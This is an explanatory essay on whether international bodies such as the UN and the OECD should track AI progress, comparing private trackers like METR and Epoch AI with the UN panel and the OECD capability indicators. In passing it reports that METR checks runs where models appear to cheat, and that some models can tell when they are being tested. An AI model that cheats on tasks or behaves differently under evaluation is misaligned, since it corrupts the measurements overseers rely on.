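# Using the UN, the OECD and other international institutions to track AI progress

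## What it means to track AI progress, and who does it now

Tracking AI progress means repeatedly measuring, by stated methods, what AI systems can do and what goes into building them. AI companies and a few private research groups do most of this work today. Several academics and technologists have proposed that states pool this work by sharing data and research through an intergovernmental body (an organisation whose members are states). The obvious candidates are the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, based in Paris, that compiles statistics and advises governments on policy.

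*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the fuller proposals, an observatory modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has advised governments on climate science since 1988. The observatory would keep a worldwide database of incidents involving AI and a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. It would also pool figures on AI spending, locations and uses, run working groups on subjects such as jobs and health care, and offer governments model laws. Its annual report would describe the state of AI and predict which technologies are likely to arrive in the next two to three years. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a narrower body in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. It would collect data on which models exist, what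 they can do, and their specifications and risks.

An earlier proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), called for each government to build its own monitoring capacity, starting with small pilot projects, and did not involve international bodies. It noted that governments manage the economy using inflation data they collect continuously, but learn about AI by occasionally convening experts, which is slow. The paper also distinguished measuring something once from monitoring it, which means repeating the same measurement to detect changes. Here, "tracking" means monitoring in this sense.

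### Three different jobs

"Pooling research on AI progress" can mean at least three things, and the proposals tend not to distinguish between them. Measurement means producing new data, for example by running tests or surveys. Scientific assessment means reviewing existing research and stating what it shows. Forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when.

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI progress by testing AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff assess a new model. They first choose the software that lets the model use tools, and tune that software on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. People check the runs that look as if the model cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the equipment breaks.

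The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific assessment, meaning an expert review of research, on general-purpose AI. It was commissioned by the governments that met at the Bletchley summit in 2023. It also contains some forecasting, with four OECD scenarios for 2030, all of which the OECD considers plausible. In the first, progress stalls after 2025, and AI systems in 2030 quickly do tasks that take people hours but remain unreliable and need a lot of human support. Measurements have already begun to test this scenario. In November 2026, METR's staff reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly. Progress did not stall in the scenario's first year, though it still could before 2030.

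A host would need different things for each job. Measurement takes engineers, computing power and access to the models. Assessment takes respected scientists and a secretariat (the permanent staff who organise, fund and support a body's work), and its quality depends on the existing research. Forecasting takes the patience to keep old predictions and score them. In the survey of specialists behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, participants rated the importance of possible research questions from one to five. The question of how to validate forecasts scored highest, at 4.62, although only eight people rated it.

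The comparison with the IPCC blurs the difference between assessment and measurement. The IPCC does no climate research of its own and runs no weather stations. It reviews published research by scientists who can use temperature records that national weather services have kept and exchanged for generations. AI has no comparable records. "An IPCC for AI" would be a body for scientific assessment, yet much of what Suleyman and Mulgan and colleagues want from it is measurement. Existing institutions, like the IPCC, tend not to do the research themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) matched international bodies to the functions that AI governance might need. It placed the OECD, the G7 and the UN's telecommunications agency under building consensus on opportunities and risks, and placed no institution under conducting or supporting safety research.

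A more modest option is for the international body mainly to provide funding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives international bodies and private philanthropy the role of supporting independent scholars where governments invest too little.

### Inputs, capabilities and effects

An indicator is a quantity that people track over time as a sign of progress. Indicators for AI measure what goes into AI systems, what the systems can do, or what effects they have. *Making sense of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides the group's work in much the same way, into drivers, progress and impacts.

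Inputs such as computing power, investment, data and skilled people are usually the easiest to count. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But investment and computing power are only indirect evidence of what a system can do. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that extending a trend line is simple, but it is hard to find an indicator that has enough data behind it and also signals something decision makers care about.

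The usual tool for tracking capabilities is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which AI systems are scored and compared. Jack Clark, a co-creator of Stanford's AI Index, compared the field in 2020 to a car industry without a standard horsepower, in which one firm advertises "foxpower" and another "flypower" (Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020)). Scores can also change very quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, the best result rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year, Stanford HAI reports.

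METR's time horizon is an attempt at a more general unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating an AI system's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, with *t* for the human time and *h* for the 50% time horizon, the curve is

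$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β, a positive number, sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

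People often misread time horizons. A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work unsupervised. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't cover all work that takes people two hours, because the tasks tested are mostly programming and have clear answers that can be checked automatically. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

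Much of the interest in these measurements concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models in this category keep changing, so a tracker that takes months to test a model may be describing one that is no longer at the frontier.

Effects are the hardest to measure because it is difficult to decide how much of an effect to attribute to AI. In the 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, Ray Perrault, another creator of the AI Index, gave the example of a self-driving car. AI is essential to the car but a fairly small share of its total cost, so it would be wrong to count either all of the investment or none of it as AI spending. Some effects look straightforward. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI, and studies show productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development.

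### Who does the tracking now

Three private trackers matter most for what follows, and the oldest is the Stanford AI Index. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed it in 2017, according to Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, and the first edition appeared late that year. It comes out annually, and the ninth edition, published in April 2026, has nine chapters on topics ranging from research and development to public opinion. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) houses it, with outside "supporting partners". Its steering committee is mostly academic but includes people from Google, Salesforce and Anthropic. Clark, who is now at Anthropic, is listed on the committee as also affiliated with the OECD.

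The Index relies heavily on data from other organizations, including LinkedIn, GitHub, the consultancy McKinsey and Epoch AI. That makes it convenient for a minister who wants one volume a year, but a gap in their data will usually be a gap in the Index too.

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers recording data on machine-learning models. It is now a nonprofit that maintains public databases on computing power, chips, investment and data centres, runs its own tests, and builds benchmarks, including FrontierMath in mathematics. During 2025 it published short pieces weekly, according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*. Its money comes overwhelmingly from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. That funder's grants, as listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding*, add up to almost $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026, and make up more than nine tenths of all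 donations with stated amounts. Epoch AI also does paid work for companies whose products it measures, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and for government bodies such as the EU's AI Office. It holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. It discloses all this and says it seeks full editorial independence in its paid work, which makes it more open than many think tanks. Still, a government that relied on Epoch AI's figures would depend on one donor continuing to fund Epoch AI.

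METR is more financially independent of AI companies. It relies on donations, including from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

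METR publishes on no fixed schedule. Between March 2025 and May 2026 it added time horizons for new models every few weeks or months, skipping some notable releases for lack of capacity. By May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. METR also works inside companies, on terms that can limit what outsiders learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,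 though METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Intergovernmental bodies also publish AI indexes, but these mostly rate countries and contain almost nothing about how fast AI itself is advancing. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, one of nine that Puerta Pereira compares, covers 174 countries and uses indicators such as fixed telephone lines per 100 inhabitants. The UN's regional commission for Latin America and the Caribbean helps publish another, which covers 19 countries. Such indexes may help a finance ministry judge whether its country is ready for AI.

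### How the UN and the OECD differ

The UN has 193 member states, including China, India and Russia. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Under the UN Charter, important questions need a two-thirds majority of those voting, and other questions need a simple majority. So the Assembly can create a new body even if a major power objects, but it cannot make that power or its companies hand over data.

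The OECD has about forty members, but China, India and Russia are not among them. China and India are "key partners", which cooperate with the OECD but have no vote, and the OECD ended Russia's application to join in 2022. India is closer to the OECD than the other two because it helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. Under the OECD's founding convention, members make decisions by mutual agreement, so any one of them can block a decision, or abstain and let the rest go ahead without it. The missing members are a real gap for tracking AI, since the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026 on the comparison that Stanford HAI used.

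The OECD and the UN differ less than one might expect in what their staff may publish. OECD staff can issue working papers with a notice that the views are not necessarily those of member countries. A report in the name of an OECD committee needs approval from that committee, on which member governments sit. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and UN offices regularly publish studies that no state has approved in advance, though member states control the offices' mandates and budgets. Staff at either organisation could probably publish a table of AI test results without asking every member first, but the table would carry only the authority of the staff.

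The larger practical difference between the OECD and the UN is in the work they already do. The OECD collects figures on AI publications, research funding, patents, open-source software and investment in start-ups (OECD, *Trends & data overview*). In 2025 it also published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI systems with human abilities. The UN's main effort is a scientific assessment by a panel of 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. In a joint announcement with the UN, the OECD (2024) described their partnership as combining its technical and analytical capabilities with the UN's global reach. Some of this is already happening, as the UN panel's preliminary report refers to contributions from the OECD.

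## Whether an intergovernmental body is needed

Governments can already read Epoch AI's databases, METR's time horizons and Stanford's AI Index for free, so a new public body would have to offer something these do not. Its supporters argue that too few people pay for shared data, that rival states might trust a common source, that most states cannot assess frontier models on their own, and that a public body would not depend on the companies it describes. These arguments support quite different bodies. There is now some evidence on each argument, because the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026.

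### What the proposals ask for

Whittlestone and Clark's most detailed example in support of government monitoring is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from companies including IBM and Microsoft, and found that their performance varied by gender and skin type. The next year the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems, found significant differences between demographic groups and published some 1,200 pages of analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to produce such results continuously rather than once every few years.

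Some of their other examples are closer to tracking progress. Governments could follow scores on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, alongside scores on harder versions that use naturally confusing photographs, or cartoons and sculptures. If only the ImageNet scores rose, officials would know that the systems were improving without becoming more robust. Governments could also count papers to see which topics researchers were focusing on, estimate the computing power used for each result, and hold contests like the one Amazon ran from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items from shelves. The suggested pilot projects include recording cases of harm nationally and tracking who controls talent, data and computing power.

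Outside researchers could do much of this work, but the core databases would stay inside government. Whittlestone and Clark also ruled out privileged access to companies' secrets, so governments would test only what any customer could buy. That covers less of the frontier now that some developers hold back their riskiest models.

In *The world needs a global AI observatory*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed an international version of the idea and explained how it would work. Each entry in the observatory's incident database would record what a system was for and how its developers trained and evaluated it. A register would list AI systems chosen by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with them and the stakes. Thousands of scientists and citizens would contribute information, and employees would have incentives to report harmful or illegal conduct. Only the planned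 annual report is mainly about how fast AI is advancing, so a government could support the observatory for its incident database and get little tracking of progress from it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists eight functions that international bodies might perform and groups them into four possible institutions.

| Proposed institution | Functions | Existing parallels | Main difficulties |
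|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | IPCC; the ozone treaty's scientific panel | Politicisation; little research to review |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards; help states apply them; monitor compliance; control inputs such as chips | UN aviation and nuclear agencies | Persuading states to join; fast-changing risks; deciding which systems to cover |
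| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop frontier AI; give more countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine partnership | Spreading dangerous technology; poor infrastructure in the countries it would serve |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct or support safety research | CERN, the physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from AI companies |

None of the eight functions is to measure AI progress. The commission comes closest, but it would review research rather than produce it, and in 2023 there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. By comparison, the 234 scientists from 66 states who wrote the IPCC assessment that the paper mentions drew on 14,000 scientific papers. The paper also suggests merging the commission with the safety project, so that one body could do research and then summarise it. Of the bodies in the paper, this would be the closest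 to a public tracker. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's authors, now co-chairs the UN panel, which resembles the commission and has no research arm.

Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that AI raises such different problems in different policy areas that a single global agency is unlikely to handle them well, and that the UN should update its existing institutions instead. This objection is stronger against a regulator than against a publisher of data, because a health ministry and a finance ministry need different rules for AI but can use the same figures on what AI systems can do.

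### Who pays for shared data

Data on AI progress is a public good in the economist's sense. One government's use of a chart leaves just as much of it for everyone else, and nobody can easily charge for it once it is public. Suppose that each of *n* states would gain *b* from a dataset that costs *c* to produce. The dataset is worth producing, but no state will pay for it alone, whenever

$$b < c < nb$$

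For benchmark scores and data on computing power, however, *c* is small. The almost $48 million that Epoch AI has received from its main funder since 2022 comes to about $250,000 for each UN member state. Epoch AI reports that one of those grants, of $2.74 million, was for a public tracker of data centres. The tracker uses satellite and permit data to follow construction at the largest sites, so it does not need governments to cooperate. The United States or China could easily pay for all of this, but neither has to, because a philanthropist pays and Epoch AI lets anyone reuse its data with credit.

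The public-good argument is therefore weak for data that already exist, but stronger for data that donors have mostly not paid for. According to the UN panel, research on AI's economic effects comes mainly from the United States, Europe and English-language uses, and AI testing covers only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. These gaps can be dangerous. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry can't detect such errors from a rising score on an English science test. The governments that would gain most from tests in such languages tend to have the least money to run them, and AI companies have few customers in those countries, so pooled funding would make a real difference.

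### Whether rival states would believe the same figures

Mulgan and colleagues think the United States, China and others could agree on an observatory because no country benefits from out-of-control AI, just as none benefits from out-of-control pathogens. This shared interest is a good reason for rivals to want accurate figures, but it does not give them a reason to believe any particular source.

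States may not need to trust an intergovernmental body to test models that anyone can buy or download. A Chinese laboratory that doubts an American score can run the test again. But test makers increasingly keep their questions private, because AI systems can memorise published answers during training. Outsiders then cannot repeat the test and have to trust whoever holds the questions. A neutral holder would be useful if states trusted it not to pass the questions to another country's companies.

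The UN panel offers modest evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on figures. Its 40 members include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Their report puts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China, a comparison unfavorable to China. But the members serve in a personal capacity and none has to endorse every point, so their agreement does not commit any government to act on the figures.

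*International Institutions for Advanced AI* gives a further reason for caution. Its table rates whether each function would serve four goals. For managing geopolitical risks, building scientific consensus is rated "no", while monitoring compliance and controlling inputs are both rated "yes". This seems right, because governments can live with disagreement about who leads on a mathematics benchmark, but would need common figures much more if they had agreed to limit AI development and suspected each other of cheating.

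An intergovernmental body could also serve governments outside the rivalry. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasts the leaders and technology executives at the June 2026 G7 meeting with a panel that all 193 UN member states established by resolution. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society together. The many governments that were not at the G7 meeting may find a source they helped to create easier to cite at home.

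### States that cannot test models themselves

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the UN panel. They also have few developers at home to learn from. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world.

This is probably the best argument for a common body, but it does not support every design. *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), an article in the Global Observatory (a policy publication unconnected with the proposed AI observatory), describes a cheap option in which national governments would do most of the data collection and analysis, while the UN would collate their reports and ask follow-up questions. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way, and the UN's aviation and nuclear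 agencies use national self-assessments.

Self-reporting works for epidemics because every country has infectious diseases and a health ministry that monitors them. Very few countries have a frontier AI developer, so the United States and China would report on nearly all the leading models, and the states that most need help would have little to report. Self-reporting might work better for tracking AI incidents and how widely people use AI, which every country can observe on its own territory.

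A review of existing research helps these states somewhat more, because it gives a small ministry a readable account that it could not have written itself. But the ministry cannot use a review to find out whether a particular model gives safe medical advice in the country's language, because that requires testing the model. Lack of expertise is therefore a reason to have a body whose engineers run tests for its members. Neither the UN panel nor the commission in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* is such a body.

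### Independence from the companies

The UN panel writes that AI companies design most of the methods for evaluating the safety of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the test data the companies choose to share. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark, who was already at Anthropic, predicted that if governments did not build their own monitoring, companies would probably fund measurement that suited their commercial interests.

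The prediction has only partly come true. Philanthropy pays for most of Epoch AI's work, and METR takes no money from AI companies. But FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known benchmark, is close to what was predicted. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 mathematics problems at its core, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI also has the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was preparing to test models on answers no developer had seen. Epoch AI may publish any model's results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

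Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, and many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know who was paying. Accounts of the contract differ slightly. Epoch AI says it could have told contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, while one of its staff, commenting under a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, wrote that the contract prevented it from disclosing the funding source. Both Epoch AI and the staff member acknowledged that it should have been more open, and Epoch AI has promised to disclose such arrangements from the start in future. The episode shows that a careful nonprofit can sign a contract that temporarily hides a funder from users of its data, though it does not show that the scores are wrong.

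A public body could refuse such contracts, but it would have funders of its own. The UN panel's secretariat lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund as donors. The panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government, but a body whose experts are nominated by states might still come under pressure. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that AI has no equivalent of climate science, an established discipline that can act as a buffer against political interests. Public funding therefore removes one conflict of interest but may introduce another, and which is worse depends on what the body is measuring. States have little reason to distort a score on a mathematics test, but more reason to distort a comparison of their own AI industries. A public tracker would still need companies' permission to test unreleased models, unless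 governments compelled them to give it.

### What could go wrong

Speed is the most obvious problem. Private trackers can publish a result as soon as it is ready. The UN panel worked quickly by UN standards, producing its report within about three months of its first meeting, with a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. But its next annual report is not due until around May 2027, ten months after the first. One of the panel's charts shows METR's time horizon doubling every 4.6 months since late 2024. If that continued, the horizon would grow by a factor of

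$$2^{10/4.6} \approx 4.5$$

between the two reports. The panel can issue thematic briefs in the meantime, though the subjects it has suggested so far, such as child safety and the environment, do not include the pace of progress.

A second worry is that an intergovernmental body will publish only what all its members can accept. Governments approve the IPCC's key documents line by line, although their changes must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that broad representation may make it harder to reach a meaningful consensus, and suggests that less formal advisory panels might suit such a fast-moving field.

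The UN panel has mostly been direct about AI capabilities. Its members had full discretion over the content and needed only broad agreement among themselves. They write that progress has not slowed and may be accelerating. They discuss Anthropic's Mythos model by name, and report that the best score on CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Other passages are more diplomatic. One on elections describes faked recordings of "a sitting Head of State" without naming the person or the country. Another lists open models from Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India and elsewhere without comparing how capable they are.

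The most important compromise was to exclude military AI from the panel's mandate, which the General Assembly set in the resolution that created it. The panel therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or military uses of AI in chemistry and biology. A UN tracker with the same mandate would have to leave out much of what defence ministries most want to know.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement. They proposed that the UN produce periodic reports with deep involvement from member states, while a separate international body continued to write annual assessments of advanced AI. Something like this now exists, since the International AI Safety Report continues alongside the UN panel. But the two are less separate than the plan implies. Bengio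 is the lead author of the Safety Report and a co-chair of the UN panel, and the panel repeatedly cites the report as evidence. If both drew the same conclusion, a government should not count that as two independent findings.

The last objection is that tracking AI progress may itself do harm. Some of the best support for it comes from Whittlestone and Clark, who favour monitoring. They write that better evaluation could help speed up progress in robotics, and that ranking AI systems by fairness would push companies to compete for the top places. A ranking by capability should have the same effect. They also hope that monitoring security-related research will give a government "a strategic edge", and expect some of this work to rely on classified data. In an intergovernmental body, that edge would give every member a reason to withhold its best information from the others.

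Publishing ordinary benchmark results probably does little harm, since companies already advertise their scores and compete over them. The harm could be serious for tests of dangerous capabilities, where even a true and careful result may help an attacker. Specialists call this an information hazard, and it was among the research questions that participants rated for *Forecasting AI Progress*. But a public body could add most to what private trackers publish through these same tests, especially on unreleased models. It would probably have to give governments the details in confidence and publish only a summary, which would make its figures harder for others to check.

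### The UN panel's benchmark chart

The first chart in the UN panel's report, adapted from Epoch AI's data, is a good test of these arguments. It plots the best published scores since January 2024 on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of 2,500 very hard questions) and GPQA Diamond (a test of PhD-level science). Scores on all three rose steeply. The best FrontierMath score, for example, went from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

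It did the same for two more of its six figures, one on the speed-up in capabilities and one on AI companies' revenue and infrastructure spending. The remaining three are a flow diagram, an illustration of how language models produce text, and a map of language coverage. So every chart in the report that shows change over time comes from one nonprofit, Epoch AI. The panel also cites Stanford's AI Index, but the Index uses Epoch AI's data too, so it is a less independent check than it seems. In 2023 Mulgan and colleagues thought the greatest risk was "multiple unconnected efforts". Three years later the efforts are so closely connected that an error at Epoch AI could spread to most of them.

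The chart is redundant as measurement, because any government could have found the same data online. It therefore cannot support the claim that the UN is needed to find out how fast AI is improving. This is not a failure by the panel, whose mandate is to synthesise existing research.

The panel did add to these figures. Forty experts from every UN region put their names to a report built around them, and the UN published a summary in its six official languages. The report also gives reasons to doubt the scores, including memorised answers, tests that have become too easy and models that can tell when they are being tested. An official in a small country can take such a report to a minister more easily than a link to an unfamiliar website.

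The panel did little to check the data. Its report presents the FrontierMath scores without mentioning that OpenAI, whose models compete for the top score, owns the core problems and has most of the solutions. The panel could have disclosed this in one sentence. It could also have asked Epoch AI for separate scores on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI was not supposed to have. For now, the legitimacy the panel lends the data comes from who signed the report, and a government that disliked the findings could use the omission to dismiss them.

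### When each side is right

The sceptics are right that tracking benchmark scores and data centres doesn't require an intergovernmental body, as long as private trackers have money, share their data and can test the leading models. Epoch AI's large new grant makes a sudden collapse in funding unlikely. Access to the models looks less secure, because developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds. If companies keep the most capable models internal, private trackers' speed will matter little, and governments may be the only ones able to insist on access.

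Supporters of a common body are right that one is needed for work that donors and companies have little reason to fund, such as testing AI models in Tigrinya or studying AI's effects in poor countries. One is also needed when someone powerful will contest the figures. For example, a regulator that wants to restrict a company's model needs evidence that does not come from that company or its rivals, and two governments that agree to limit AI development need evidence that neither of them controls.

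Meeting these needs may not require a new organisation. The Carnegie Council (2023), an ethics institute, proposed running a global observatory inside an existing neutral body, because creating a new one would take time. Its *Soft Law in International AI Governance* adds that the observatory could start without a treaty. The work would have to include running tests, or at least checking other people's, whoever hosts it. If governments want only a periodic review of the research, the UN panel already provides one. In that case, they would gain more by giving a little money to the private trackers the panel relies on than by creating a second panel.

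## Choosing what to measure and how

A body that runs tests, or checks other people's, first has to decide what to test for. Epoch AI and METR mostly use tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming problems. The OECD started from the abilities people use at school and at work, then looked for evidence that AI systems had them. The resulting AI Capability Indicators are the fullest attempt by an intergovernmental body to describe what AI can do.

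### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published a trial version of the indicators in June 2025, in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The team behind them works on education and skills at the OECD, which also runs PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. In *From PISA to AI* (2025), the team describes its long-term hope as "a PISA for AI".

The OECD gives several reasons for measuring abilities instead of work tasks. A modern economy contains thousands of distinct tasks, too many for an official to follow, and a single task often needs several skills that AI has to very different degrees. Human abilities also change slowly, so a scale built on them should last longer than a benchmark, which AI companies may beat within a year.

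The scales took five years to develop. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked on them. In late 2024, 25 researchers reviewed them, some judging the whole framework and others a single scale. The experts also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the trial version.

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving pages in Google Search. Level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. For the levels in between, the experts put what AI could already do into the lower ones and what remained difficult into the upper ones. The OECD acknowledges that this is why every rating was 2 or 3. A rating of 3 therefore mainly shows where the experts drew the line between solved and unsolved problems in November 2024, and does not mean that AI has covered three fifths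 of the distance to human ability.

The experts rated the best system of any kind in each area, so the nine ratings describe quite different machines.

| Scale | Rating | Leading systems in November 2024 | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Sound reasoning; freedom from invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | A body and an identity (GPT-4o); problem-solving skill (AIBO) |
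| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning and logic software | Ability to handle problems in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system | Intentions of its own; self-assessment |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Ability to judge their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning from interaction with the world |
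| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Ability to cope with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | Ability to work in cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots; industrial automation | Reliable multi-step work and collaboration with people |

The evidence behind these ratings varies a lot, as the OECD explains scale by scale. The vision rating has the most. Experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found half of them at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also collected opinions on 32 component skills from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT. For metacognition, the experts used three existing benchmarks, one of which tests whether a model can tell if a fact is knowable. For knowledge, learning and memory, they inferred systems'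 abilities from their design. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark and social interaction has few, so those two ratings are based on examples and judgment.

The rules for awarding a level are also unsettled. One chapter requires a system to show most aspects of a level reliably, while another requires all of them. The difference matters for language, where the experts placed models right at the threshold of level 3 and gave them the benefit of the doubt. Different authors also expected AI to overcome hallucination (stating false things as fact) at level 3 on one scale and level 5 on two others. Some scales compare AI with an average person, and others compare it with an expert. Such faults are normal in a trial version, and the OECD itself points out several, but they make it risky to compare the scales.

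### One scale in full: problem solving

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale. In the early decades of AI, a problem's difficulty depended mainly on the type of solution it needed and the number of alternatives to search through. Forbus and Kyllonen think most of the remaining difficulty lies in expert knowledge and in turning a messy everyday situation into a problem that a machine can work on, and the scale's five levels reflect that view.

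| Level | What a system at this level can do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Find and solve messy real-world problems that cut across several fields and involve other people, using unwritten know-how as well as technical knowledge. It would form long-term relationships, settle conflicts and notice subtle problems such as bullying. |
| 4 | Solve everyday common-sense problems and some professional ones, for example in medicine or law. It can follow a complicated social situation, spot what needs solving and work out an approach. It builds rapport with users and gets better with experience. |
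| 3 | Take a problem described in ordinary words, like the word problems in exams, and turn it into a formal one. It can also reason about people's intentions and about ethics when someone states the problem directly. |
| 2 | Solve problems stated in a field's own technical terms, combining calculation with reasoning about space, time and how a situation may change. |
| 1 | Solve fully specified problems, such as equations, schedules or a simple diagnosis from test results. |

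The experts rated AI at level 2 because of fairly old technology. Rule-based planners and logic solvers already beat people at narrow jobs such as planning logistics. Language models could accept problems in everyday language, which is a level 3 skill, but they were so brittle that the experts put them closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. The experts thought the same of the preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model that OpenAI released in late 2024. *From PISA to AI* left later models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition.

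The OECD planned to update the ratings at the beginning of 2026, start monthly expert surveys that year and begin developing its own tests in 2027. The update seems not to have appeared. In June 2026 the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page listed no new ratings, though it did list a study of jobs that builds on the scales. A government that consults the ratings today is probably reading about systems from two years ago.

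For problem solving, a rating of 2 is now clearly too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scores 98% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath (Tier 4), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Systems like these can easily handle the mathematics and science in level 3.

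Level 4 is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra can fill in a tax return, format a legal document and work on a circuit board. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer for office work, it scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task. That is impressive but less consistent than the OECD requires. A person also told the model what to do in each of these cases, whereas level 4 includes noticing a problem in a complicated social setting. A fair rating in late 2026 would probably be 3, with parts of level 4.

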